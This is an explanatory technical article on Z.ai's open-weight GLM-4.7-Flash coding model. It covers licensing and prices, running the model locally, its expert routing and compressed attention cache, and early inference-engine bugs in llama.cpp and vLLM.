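# GLM-4.7-Flash: Z.ai's open-weight model for local coding and agent work

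## What Z.ai released in January 2026

GLM-4.7-Flash is a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 19 January 2026, mainly for writing software. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes each new token from the ones before it using parameters, which are numbers learned in training. DEV.co's *GLM-4.7-Flash*, a summary of the model's entry on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a total of 31.2 billion parameters.

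Anyone can download those parameters, also called weights, and run the model on their own computer. A model released this way is called open-weight. This is less open than what most programmers understand by "open source", because Z.ai released the weights but not the text it trained them on.

GLM-4.7-Flash is small by Z.ai's standards. GLM-4.7, which the company released four weeks earlier, is more than eleven times as large and far too big for an ordinary computer. Z.ai's release log, *New Released*, describes Flash as "the free-tier version of GLM-4.7".

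### Z.ai and the GLM line

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. It grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a computer science research group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. Outside China, the company was called Zhipu AI until July 2025. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, eleven days before Flash came out. The United States Commerce Department had put the company on its Entity List a year earlier, citing national security. The listing restricts what American firms may export to Z.ai but does not ban the use of its models.

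GLM stands for General Language Model, a name that dates from a 2022 research paper. The generation that includes GLM-4.7-Flash began with GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025. GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters and used 32 billion of them, called the "active" parameters, for any one token, according to Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter. Z.ai's recent models all use only a minority of their parameters at a time. GLM-4.6, which could take in longer texts, followed on 30 September, and GLM-4.7 on 22 December.

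Z.ai presented GLM-4.7 mainly as an improvement in programming. Its guide to the series, *GLM-4.7*, reports that the model solved 73.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 5.8 percentage points more than GLM-4.6. The tasks in that test are real bugs from open-source projects. Z.ai also tested both models on 100 of its own programming tasks and found GLM-4.7 more stable. It attributes much of the improvement to the model's reasoning before each action when working inside a coding tool.

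Simon Willison's *GLM-5* (2026) lists GLM-4.7 as a 717 GB download with 368 billion parameters. The parameter count is probably a slip. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 717 GB comes to about 358 billion, the number a commenter on the programming forum Hacker News reported. Flash would be about 62 GB at the same two bytes per parameter.

### What the model takes in and puts out

Flash handles only text, so it cannot process screenshots or audio recordings. Z.ai advertises applications with cameras and gesture control in its guide to the series, but the model only writes the code for them, and other software has to process the images. The model's Hugging Face entry lists English and Chinese as its languages.

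On the model card, the page that accompanies the download, Z.ai labels the model "30B-A3B". It has 30 billion parameters in total, rounded down, of which about 3 billion are active. For technical background, the card links to a report on GLM-4.5, a much larger model from the previous summer, so readers will find less in it about how Z.ai trained Flash than its length might suggest.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. Z.ai rounds Flash's to 200,000; OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026), the model's page at a company that resells access to many models, lists the exact figure, 202,752. Z.ai's rule of thumb is that one token is about three quarters of an English word, so the window holds roughly 150,000 words, the length of a long novel. The window must also hold the model's output. Z.ai allows up to 131,072 tokens of output, which would leave only about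 72,000 for input.

A window of this size is mostly useful for agents, since few people type enough into a chat box to fill it. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step until the task is done. Given a bug report, a coding agent might search the project for the faulty function, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The model only writes text, so a separate program, called the harness, supplies the tools and carries out the commands. Z.ai advertises its models as compatible with two well-known harnesses, Claude Code and Cline. Every file the agent opens and every error message it gets back takes up space in the window, so a long session can fill it.

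Coding is not the only use that Z.ai had in mind. Its guide also recommends Flash for Chinese writing, translation, long documents and role-play.

### Licence and prices

Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone may run the model, change it, build it into a product and sell the result, provided that they keep the copyright notice, and Z.ai gives no warranty. The licence appears in the metadata of Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash*, a modified copy from a company that prepares open models for smaller machines. Unsloth corrected the template that turns a conversation into input for the model and published the result, which the licence allows without asking permission. At one point Z.ai's model card listed 70 compressed versions by other people and 57 versions with further training.

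People who do not want to run the model themselves can use it through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model on Z.ai's servers. As of May 2026, Z.ai's price list, *Pricing*, shows no charge for Flash input or output. A paid version, GLM-4.7-FlashX, costs $0.07 per million tokens of input and $0.40 per million tokens of output. Input that the server has recently processed and still holds in its cache costs $0.01 per million tokens. The large GLM-4.7 costs $0.60 for input and $2.20 for output, between five and nine times as much as FlashX. Z.ai still offered Flash for free after it released a newer Flash model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August 2026.

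Toolnavs' *Z.ai Released GLM-4.7-Flash Weights and API*, a news item on a site that catalogues AI tools, reports from Z.ai's developer documentation that free users can run only one request at a time. That is tolerable for one person with one agent, but a team, or a program that sends work to several agents in parallel, would soon have requests waiting. Z.ai offers FlashX, which it describes as the faster version, for that kind of use.

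Z.ai had offered free access before. GMT8 Press' *The Zhipu GLM-4.7-Flash is officially launched and open-sourced* (2026) reported that Flash would replace an older free model, GLM-4.5-Flash, on BigModel.cn, Z.ai's platform in China. The international price list still included both models in May.

The MIT licence also lets other companies host the model and charge for it without paying Z.ai. OpenRouter lists it at $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, almost exactly the price of FlashX.

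### Why people run a model at home

Saving money is a weak reason to run the model on one's own computer, since Z.ai offers it for free. Even at FlashX prices, an agent that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 in an afternoon costs only 18 cents. A $2,000 computer would have to replace about 11,000 such afternoons to pay for itself, not counting electricity. The financial case is better for someone who already owns a suitable machine, as many programmers and video game players do.

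Privacy is the stronger argument for running a model locally. A coding agent reads whatever is in the project, which may include passwords, a client's data or code that an employer forbids anyone to share. With a local model, none of it has to go to an outside server. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the large GLM-4.7, who had spent several thousand dollars on a machine with several graphics processors, thought that privacy and "deep integration with the model itself" were the only good reasons left for generating code locally. The commenter said paid access to the best models was cheaper and gave far better results. That is one person's experience with different hardware and a different model, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion.

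Running a model locally also gives users more control. A company can change a hosted model, raise its price or withdraw it, and its servers can become overloaded. In late February 2026 Z.ai ran so short of computing capacity that it restricted new sign-ups, but this didn't affect anyone who had downloaded Flash's weights. Another Hacker News commenter, writing about GLM-4.7, most liked the prospect of usable coding help that didn't depend on any of the large providers.

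Memory is the main obstacle to running the model at home. To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs all its parameters in the computer's working memory or in that of its graphics processor, and 62 GB is more than most home machines have. People reduce the memory needed by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. LM Studio is a popular desktop program for running models, and its entry for the series, *GLM-4.7*, lists a minimum of 16 GB for the smallest version, which many laptops have.

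Speed is the other limit. For each new token, the machine has to fetch the active parameters from memory, which on home hardware usually takes longer than the calculation. A model with 3 billion active parameters therefore has a great speed advantage over one with 32 billion. In the same discussion of the large GLM-4.7, one commenter said a Mac with 512 GB of memory, for about $10,000, could certainly run it, while another warned that a home setup would be so slow that the buyer would soon regret the purchase.

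Running any of these models also requires an inference engine, the software that loads the parameters and does the computing. At launch, Z.ai named two, vLLM and SGLang, and only their development versions could run Flash. Z.ai's sample commands are for a server, since they split the model across four graphics processors. Owners of ordinary computers more often use llama.cpp, an engine that also runs on CPUs, and Unsloth's copy of the model came with a note on how to set it up in llama.cpp.

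### The claim and the two comparison models

On the model card, Z.ai calls Flash "the strongest model in the 30B class". The card does not define the class, but the term usually means models with about 30 billion total parameters. To support the claim, Z.ai provides a table comparing Flash with two other open-weight models, which it chose, on seven benchmarks. Flash has the best score on five of them.

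One is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. As in Flash's label, "30B-A3B" means that the model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. "Thinking" means that it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and "2507" means July 2025. The other is gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models that OpenAI published in August 2025. They were the first language models whose weights OpenAI had released since GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI meant the smaller one for machines with 16 GB of memory. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and gpt-oss-20b use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as Z.ai's.

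| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters in all | Active per token | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Z.ai | 19 January 2026 | 31.2 billion | about 3 billion | 202,752 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Alibaba | July 2025 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 262,144 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 131,072 |

The Qwen model is nearly the same size as Flash. OpenAI's model has a third fewer parameters, so it only loosely fits the 30B class, but it does about as much computing per token as the other two. Both were more than five months old when Z.ai made the comparison.

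## How the model uses a tenth of its parameters at a time

GLM-4.7-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to small parallel networks called experts, and only a few of these run for any one token. In each layer that has experts, a component called the router selects which ones run for each token.

### The path of one token

The model starts by looking up the token in a table that holds a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, for each of the 154,880 tokens in its vocabulary. The vector passes through 47 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector without using any other token's vector. The model adds each result to the vector. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the inference engine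 uses those scores to pick the next token.

In a "dense" model, the feed-forward network is one large block that runs in full for every token. Flash has a block like that only in its first layer. Each of the other 46 layers has 64 routed experts, of which four run for each token, and one shared expert, which always runs. These numbers appear in *GLM-4.7-Flash-APEX-GGUF*, a page by Myric, a Hugging Face user who publishes compressed versions of the model. The cloud company Vultr lists the same numbers of layers and routed experts, and the same vector length, on its page *GLM-4.7-Flash*. vLLM's code builds the same structure, with dense blocks in as many initial layers as the configuration specifies and expert layers after that.

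An expert is a small feed-forward network made of three matrices. Two of them, "gate" and "up", each turn the 2,048 numbers into 1,536. The expert passes the gate result through a smooth function called SiLU, multiplies it number by number with the up result, and uses the third matrix, "down", to get back to 2,048 numbers:

E(x) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · x) × (W_up · x) )

All 64 routed experts and the shared expert have this form and the same size. They differ only in their learned parameter values.

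### How the router chooses

The router is tiny. For each expert i it has a vector wᵢ of 2,048 learned numbers, which it multiplies with the token's vector x to get a single number, the logit. A sigmoid function squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

sᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ · x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wᵢ · x))

Each expert also has a balancing bias bᵢ, a fixed number that doesn't depend on the token. The router chooses the four experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ. It then drops the bias and works out how much each chosen expert counts from the scores alone:

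gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of s over the four chosen experts)

Suppose the five best experts for a token have scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.58, and only the last has a bias, of 0.05. The bias raises its score to 0.63, so it replaces the expert with 0.60 in fourth place. Its weight still depends on its original score of 0.58, so the four weights are 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19 (they add up to 1 before rounding).

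The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight, adds up the four results, multiplies the sum by a constant λ from the configuration, and adds the output of the shared expert:

y = λ · (g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + g₄E₄(x)) + E_shared(x)

The shared expert has no score or weight because it is always used. vLLM implements the layer this way and hardcodes the sigmoid. It computes the logits with 32-bit numbers, although most of the model uses 16 bits. The extra precision makes rounding less likely to swap two experts with nearly equal scores.

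### Why the router has a bias

Without correction, a router tends to overuse a few experts. The experts it happens to pick most often early on are trained on more tokens, so they improve faster, and the router then picks them even more. The rest learn little but still take up memory. Uneven use also slows training on large clusters, where the experts are spread across processors that all have to wait for the busiest one.

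The older remedy was to add a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the loss that training minimises. This works, but the router then learns partly to even out use rather than to improve predictions. In 2024 DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, published an alternative that needs no such penalty to balance the load. After each training step, the training program counts how many tokens each expert received, then lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones by a small fixed amount. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, not how their outputs are weighted, so it disturbs the layer's output very little.

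Flash uses this method. Myric lists its routing type as "noaux_tc", which is DeepSeek's name for the method; "noaux" means "no auxiliary loss". The biases stay fixed after training and are included in the download, with 64 for each expert layer.

Some evidence suggests that the balancing worked. Before compressing the model, Myric ran it on a collection of text that was about 70% code and recorded which experts the router used. In nearly every layer the router used all 64 experts at least once, and in the rest it used 63. This is a weak test, because an expert counts as used even if it ran only once in the whole collection, but it does rule out large numbers of dead experts.

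### What the experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject, as their name suggests, with one handling Python and another medicine. Some have found experts that the router selects more often for particular subjects, while others have found that its choices depend mostly on the token, whatever the subject.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied the neurons inside the experts of six models, including GLM-4.7-Flash. Each expert in Flash has 1,536 neurons, one for each number in its intermediate result. The researchers fed the models chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and measured how much each neuron contributed to the output, taking into account the weight the router gave its expert. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of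 text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds.

So the models do specialise, but their experts don't divide neatly by subject. In Flash, an average of 18% of the experts in a layer, or about 12 of the 64, held 83% of the neurons that mattered for only one kind of text. These experts' share of the router's choices was almost 20 percentage points higher on text from their own subject than on other text. But they also worked on other subjects, so someone who only writes code would still lose something by deleting the "medical experts".

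### Counting the parameters

The published dimensions are enough to work out most of the parameter count by hand. One expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 1,536 numbers:

3 × 2,048 × 1,536 = 9.4 million parameters

Each layer has 64 routed experts, and across 46 layers they total 27.8 billion parameters, or 89% of the model. For each token, a layer runs only four of its routed experts plus the shared expert. These five have 47 million parameters per layer, or 2.2 billion over the 46 layers.

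The input table and the output matrix each have 154,880 × 2,048 parameters, about 0.32 billion. The download also includes an extra layer with 1.28 billion parameters, which drafts tokens for the main model to check. Engines can ignore this layer, but some software includes it in the layer count and lists 48 layers instead of 47. Without it, the total is 29.9 billion parameters, which may be why Z.ai calls Flash a 30B model.

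Subtracting all of this from the total of 31.2 billion leaves about 1.1 billion for attention, the dense first layer and the routers. The routers account for only 6 million of that.

| Part of the model | Parameters stored | Parameters used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 27.8 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Shared experts | 0.4 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Attention, dense first layer, routers | about 1.1 billion | about 1.1 billion |
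| Input table | 0.3 billion | one row of 2,048 numbers |
| Output matrix | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Draft layer | 1.3 billion | none, unless the engine drafts tokens |
| Total | 31.2 billion | about 3.6 billion |

Sources disagree about the number of active parameters. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, uses the label "A3B", meaning about 3 billion, and Vultr gives the same figure. Unsloth's guide to running the model, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, and Myric both give about 3.6 billion. None of them shows the calculation, but the output matrix probably accounts for most of the difference. The active parameters total about 3.6 billion with the matrix and about 3.3 billion without it, which rounds to 3 billion.

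The higher number is the better guide to speed because the model multiplies by the whole output matrix for each token it writes, but reads only one row of the input table. OpenAI counts gpt-oss-20b's 3.6 billion active parameters the same way, including the output matrix but not the input table, so the two figures are comparable.

### What the design saves

A mixture of experts saves computation. Using a parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so Flash needs about 7 billion operations per token. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would need about 60 billion.

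On home machines, the saving in memory traffic matters more. At two bytes per parameter, a computer running Flash must read about 7 GB of parameters from memory for each token it generates, compared with 60 GB for the dense model. If the computer can read 100 GB per second, that limits Flash to about 14 tokens per second and the dense model to fewer than two. Real speeds are lower because the computer also has to read the data that attention stored for earlier tokens. Compressing the parameters raises both limits.

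The saving in traffic shrinks when the model processes many tokens together, such as when it reads a long prompt or a server handles many users at once, because different tokens need different experts. If the choices were independent and evenly spread, 32 tokens would together use 87% of the experts in a layer, and 100 tokens would use practically all of them. The machine then has to fetch almost every expert, though it can use each one for several tokens. The saving in computation doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

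The design doesn't reduce storage. There are 635,376 ways to choose four experts out of 64, and the router's choice in one layer depends on the results of the layers before it, so the engine can't determine in advance which experts a token will need. Flash therefore needs its full 62 GB before compression to keep all of them ready.

One way around this is to permanently remove parts of the experts. Zhou and colleagues used their measurements to cut the least important neurons from all the experts. With three quarters of the neurons left, the six models kept on average between 91% and 98% of their original performance. On Flash, one version of the method averaged 2.91 percentage points higher across eleven tasks than REAP, which removes whole experts. Keeping half of the neurons reduced the models' graphics memory use by 36% to 43%. The saving is less than half because attention, the input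 table and the output matrix stay at full size.

### The routing fault of January 2026

Many people who tried Flash at home in its first days ran it with the wrong experts because a settings file was missing one line.

*support Glm4MoeLite* (ddh0, 2026) added support for the model to llama.cpp. Two reviewers approved the change on 19 January, the day Z.ai released the model. Six of its nine edits dealt with how llama.cpp splits text into tokens and recognises the end of a turn. For the model's computation, llama.cpp could reuse its existing code for DeepSeek-V2, an older DeepSeek model with a very similar structure.

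That code supports two ways of turning logits into scores, sigmoid and softmax, and each model file can specify which one to use. Files for DeepSeek-V2 often omit this setting, so llama.cpp assumes softmax when it is missing, which is correct for DeepSeek-V2 but wrong for Flash. Z.ai's configuration file didn't specify the scoring function, so the files converted from it didn't either. vLLM didn't have this problem because its code for the GLM models always uses sigmoid.

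Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum of these powers over all 64 experts. The scores add up to 1, so they average 1/64, or about 0.016. Sigmoid scores are independent and often lie around 0.5. Both functions rank the experts in the same order, since a higher logit always gives a higher score. Without the biases, llama.cpp would therefore have chosen the right experts even with the wrong function. But training had set the biases to suit sigmoid scores, and they were far too large relative to softmax scores.

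In a made-up example, expert A has a logit of 0.85 and no bias. Expert B has a logit of 0.41 and a bias of 0.05. The other 62 experts have logits and biases of 0.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid score | 0.701 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| Sigmoid score plus bias | 0.701 | 0.651 | 0.500 |
| Softmax score | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Softmax score plus bias | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.015 |

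If the router could pick only one expert, it would pick A with sigmoid scores and B with softmax scores. The bias is a small correction to the sigmoid scores, so it matters only when experts' scores are close. But the same bias is more than twice B's softmax score, so the router would pick B over A for almost any token. It would keep choosing the experts with the largest biases, almost regardless of the text.

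The weights are also wrong, even when the right experts are chosen. If A and B were the only two experts chosen, the sigmoid would weight them 54 to 46, while softmax would weight them 61 to 39. Errors like these occurred in all 46 expert layers, and each layer passed its faulty output to the next.

The model still wrote text, which made the fault harder to spot. AI-Radar's *Issues in the GLM-4.7-Flash implementation in llama.cpp* reported that llama.cpp's next-token probabilities differed notably from vLLM's. Two engines running the same parameters on the same text should agree almost exactly, so a large difference points to a mistake in one of them. AI-Radar thought this might explain the endless loops and excessive reasoning users were seeing, but did not identify the cause.

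In a note dated 21 January in its guide, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, Unsloth attributed the looping and poor outputs to the use of softmax instead of sigmoid, and said that llama.cpp had fixed the bug. Unsloth added the missing line to its own copy of the configuration, remade its compressed files and asked everyone to download them again. Anyone who judged Flash by running it in llama.cpp before the fix was not really judging the model that Z.ai had trained.

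The fix in llama.cpp adds an exception to the old rule. If a file doesn't specify a scoring function, llama.cpp now checks whether the model has 47 or 48 layers and a vocabulary of exactly 154,880 tokens, and if so it uses the sigmoid. An updated llama.cpp should therefore choose the right experts even with an old file. But if someone trains Flash further, adds a few tokens to its vocabulary and converts the result without specifying the scoring function, llama.cpp will go back to softmax without any warning.

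## How the model stores a long conversation

The experts process each token on its own, so anything GLM-4.7-Flash uses from earlier in a conversation has to come through attention. The inference engine stores some of attention's results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV (key-value) cache, grows with the conversation. With ordinary attention, the cache for Flash's full 200,000-token window would take more than 190 GB, about three times the size of the model. Flash uses a compressed form that takes about 11 GB.

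### Attention and the KV cache

Flash has 20 attention heads in each of its 47 layers. The heads work in parallel, and each can pick up a different kind of relationship between tokens. For every token, a head computes three vectors of 256 numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query q with the key k of each earlier token, and with the token's own key, to get a score:

score = (q · k) / 16

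The divisor is the square root of 256 and stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The layer combines the sums from all 20 heads into one vector of 2,048 numbers. In a coding session, a high weight on a token from 50,000 tokens ago lets the model reuse a function name from a file it read then.

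A token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same as the text gets longer. The engine can compute them once and keep them in a cache. It doesn't keep the queries, because each one is used only while the model processes its own token. Without the cache, the engine would have to run the whole conversation through the model again for every token it writes.

The price of this is memory. Storing full keys and values for one token would take:

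2 × 47 layers × 20 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 962,560 bytes

The first 2 is for the key and the value, and the last is the size in bytes of a 16-bit number. The total is almost a megabyte per token.

Many models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the two models Z.ai compared with Flash, has 32 heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers wide. Marie (2026) calculated in *The KV-Cache of Small MoEs* that the model needs about 98 KB per token.

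### How Flash compresses keys and values

Flash uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with DeepSeek-V2. The engine stores one short vector per layer instead of 20 keys and 20 values, and that vector contains enough information to rebuild them all.

First, a learned matrix compresses the token's vector h from 2,048 numbers to 512. The result, c, is the latent vector:

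c = W_c · h

A second matrix produces 64 more numbers, which the model rotates according to the token's position in the text:

r = rotate(W_r · h, position)

The engine stores c and r, 576 numbers in all. These sizes match Flash's configuration, which sets the latent vector to 512 numbers and the position part to 64. To get the key and value for head i, it uses two more learned matrices, Kᵢ and Vᵢ:

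keyᵢ = Kᵢ · c, followed by r (192 + 64 = 256 numbers)

valueᵢ = Vᵢ · c (256 numbers)

Each head has its own Kᵢ and Vᵢ, but all 20 heads share the position part. Training adjusts the compressing and rebuilding matrices together, so the model learns to store the information its heads use in those 512 numbers.

The rotation gives attention a sense of distance. It treats the 64 numbers as 32 pairs, each a point on a plane, and turns each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The query has a matching part that the model rotates in the same way. When a head compares the two, the result depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they are in the text. The pairs, numbered j = 0 to 31, turn at different speeds:

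angle per token = 1,000,000^(−2j/64) radians

The first pair turns by one radian per token, so it separates neighbouring tokens well but returns to nearly the same angle about every six tokens. The last pair makes only about a twentieth of a turn over the whole 202,752-token window, so it can separate tokens that are very far apart.

### Rebuilding the keys or working without them

vLLM has two ways of using the stored vectors. When it reads a prompt, it rebuilds the keys and values. This is worthwhile because many new tokens are in process at once and can all use the same rebuilt keys.

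When the model writes, it processes one token at a time, and rebuilding every earlier key for each new token would waste a great deal of work. vLLM avoids this by changing the order of multiplication. For the part of the query that has no position information:

q · (Kᵢ · c) = (Kᵢᵀ · q) · c

On the left, the engine has to rebuild a key for every earlier token. On the right, it converts the query to 512 numbers once and compares the result directly with the stored latent vectors. It can treat the values similarly, taking the weighted sum of the latent vectors first and then multiplying by Vᵢ once. Red Hat's *A Compressed Summary* calls this "matrix absorption" and traces it to the DeepSeek-V2 paper. Apart from rounding, both methods give the same result.

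Absorption is also why the position part is separate. If the model rotated the whole key, the rotation between q and Kᵢ would differ for each earlier token, so the engine could no longer convert the query just once.

Rebuilding the numbers for 200,000 earlier tokens all at once would take about 3.6 GB of temporary memory for a single layer, so vLLM rebuilds a long context in chunks and merges the partial results.

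### How much memory the cache needs

The compressed cache needs one eighteenth of the memory that full keys and values would take:

47 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 54,144 bytes per token

Marie reached the same figure and did the calculation for three other models of about the same size. Multiplying the figures per token by the length of the conversation gives these totals:

| Model and form of cache | Per token | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
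|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, full keys and values | 962.6 KB | 30.8 GB | 123.2 GB | 192.5 GB |
| Flash, MLA | 54.1 KB | 1.7 GB | 6.9 GB | 10.8 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98.3 KB | 3.1 GB | 12.6 GB | 19.7 GB |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.5 KB | 0.7 GB | 2.6 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 6.1 KB | 0.2 GB | 0.8 GB | 1.2 GB |

With MLA, the uncompressed model and a 200,000-token cache together need about 73 GB, compared with 255 GB if the cache held full keys and values. An engine can also halve the MLA cache by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16, with some loss of precision.

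Flash's cache is a little over half the size of Qwen3's, but newer designs need much smaller ones. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a later Alibaba model, uses ordinary attention in only 10 of its 40 layers, and Nemotron 3 Nano, from the chip company Nvidia, uses it in 6 of 52. Most of their other layers either store nothing about earlier tokens or summarise them in a state that doesn't grow with the conversation.

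Some published memory figures for Flash are wrong. Myric gives 342 GB for ordinary attention over the full window, but the formula gives 195 GB. *GLM-4.7-Flash: 128k Context on a Single Consumer GPU*, a setup guide, gives 29 GB for 128,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the correct amount. Both sources are much closer on the compressed cache. Myric gives 11 GB for the full window, and the guide gives about 8 GB for 128,000 tokens.

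### The missing entry in vLLM

At release, vLLM didn't use the compressed cache. Its code for Flash includes both MLA and ordinary attention, and vLLM chooses between them by checking a list of model types known to use MLA. Flash's type, "glm4_moe_lite", was not on the list, so vLLM loaded Flash with ordinary attention and rebuilt and stored the full keys and values for every token.

Users noticed the memory problem at once. One of the first threads on the discussion page of Z.ai's model card, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, was titled "Enormous KV-cache size?" and drew 23 replies. The Kaitchup's *This Week*, from Marie's newsletter, reported that an Nvidia card with 96 GB of memory had room for only about 20,000 tokens, a tenth of what Marie expected from an ordinary model of this size. This is consistent with the fault, since 20,000 tokens at 962 KB each take up 19 GB, roughly what is left on such a card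 after the 62 GB model, working memory and a safety margin. The same 19 GB would hold about 355,000 tokens in compressed form, far more than the model can process at once.

People who didn't know about MLA could easily blame the model's size for a short context. *vLLM Tuning For Low Memory* (2026), published the day after the release, describes a day of adjusting settings on a machine with two 32 GB graphics cards. With uncompressed parameters, the model ran with a context of only 8,000 tokens. A version with 4-bit parameters allowed 82,000. The post attributes these limits to the size of the parameters and doesn't mention MLA. But full keys and values for 82,000 tokens take 39 GB even at 8 bits per number, the setting used in the post, while the compressed form would take 2.2 GB. With the compressed cache, the 4-bit version would probably have had room for the whole context window.

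In the thread *Make GLM-4.7-Flash go BRRRRR* on Nvidia's developer forum, a user fixed the problem by adding the missing name to the list with a single command. A patch titled "Add glm4_moe_lite to MLA detection" made the same change in vLLM itself, but vLLM's developers had not yet merged it when The Kaitchup wrote about it. marksverdhei later announced on *GLM-4.7-Flash FP8*, the page for an 8-bit version of the model, that the fixes were in the main version of vLLM. The Kaitchup was surprised that Z.ai had missed the problem, since the company had clearly tested the model in vLLM.

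This fault, unlike the routing fault in llama.cpp, should not have made the model's answers worse, because ordinary attention and MLA compute the same result from the same parameters. But it made Flash look unsuitable for long conversations on home hardware.

At least one guide still gave that impression after the fault was fixed. *Deploying GLM-4.7-Flash on Vast.ai*, from a company that rents out graphics processors, says that Flash uses ordinary multi-head attention and needs ten times as much cache per token as Qwen3. It advises readers who want the full context to get more than 250 GB of graphics memory, over three times what the model and its compressed cache take up. Yet the guide later requires a special version of SGLang because the standard one "lacks MLA support for GLM-4.7-Flash". The mistake probably comes from the model's configuration, which lists 20 key-value heads. In an ordinary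 model that would mean 20 stored keys and values per layer, but in Flash the engine can rebuild all 20 from one stored vector.

### What MLA costs when the model writes

MLA saves memory but requires more arithmetic. When the model writes, each head compares 576 numbers for every stored token and then adds up 512, which takes 1,088 multiplications in total. With full keys and values, each step would take 256, for a total of 512.

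This comes to about 2 million operations per stored token over all heads and layers, counting additions too. At 200,000 tokens, attention needs about 409 billion operations for each new token, compared with about 7 billion for the active parameters. The model therefore generates text more slowly as a conversation gets longer. In the Nvidia forum thread, the speed fell from about 41 tokens per second with an almost empty context to 13.5 with 195,000 tokens.

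The extra arithmetic is often worthwhile on home machines, where memory traffic usually limits speed. At 200,000 tokens, the engine reads 10.8 GB of cache for each new token instead of 192.5 GB. It performs about 38 operations for each byte it reads, compared with one for full keys and values. Graphics processors can generally keep up, but an ordinary CPU may not.

The GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a much larger Z.ai model that followed Flash, discusses this computation and contrasts MLA's 576-number comparison with the 128 numbers in grouped-query attention. According to the report, DeepSeek chose the number of heads in DeepSeek-V3 to suit one Nvidia processor, the H800, and that number is wrong for other hardware.

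The developers widened each head from 192 to 256 numbers and removed a third of the heads, which left the number of parameters and the computation in training unchanged. Generating text now takes less computation. An absorbed head always compares 576 numbers, whatever the width of the keys it could rebuild, so a third fewer heads means a third fewer comparisons.

Flash's heads are the same width as this variant's, 256 numbers, of which 64 are for position. The configuration of GLM-5.1 on Hugging Face has the same widths and the same 512-number latent vector, but 64 heads to Flash's 20. Z.ai was therefore probably already using the wider heads when it designed Flash. It is unknown whether Z.ai also removed a third of Flash's heads, because it has published no earlier design. If it did start from 30 heads, the change reduced the attention arithmetic by a third when the model writes.

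MLA can also reduce accuracy. In the GLM-5 Team's first experiments, a model with MLA scored 33.5 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, while one with grouped-query attention scored 38.5. The team traced the gap to Muon, the algorithm that adjusted the parameters in training, which treated the matrices for all heads as one block. When the team had Muon process each head's matrices separately, MLA scored just under 37 with either head width. The team describes this as matching grouped-query attention, though MLA still scored almost two points lower on HumanEval. Z.ai hasn't said whether it trained Flash with this change.

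### How well the model uses a long context

A model with room for 200,000 tokens may not make good use of them. RULER, a set of artificial tests, measures this with tasks on long texts, such as finding several hidden numbers, following a chain of variable assignments or listing the most frequent words. A program generates the tests, so researchers can make the texts as long as they like.

According to the GLM-5 report, Flash scores 92.96 out of 100 on texts of 32,000 tokens and 79.21 on texts of 128,000, on tasks that are simpler than most programming work. An older Z.ai model with 9 billion parameters and grouped-query attention scores 75.28 at 128,000 tokens, slightly below Flash. The report has no results for the last 70,000 or so tokens of Flash's window, where the score is probably even lower. The drop is a reason for someone using Flash as a coding agent to start a new session for each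 task, even when there is plenty of memory left.

### An experiment with sparse attention

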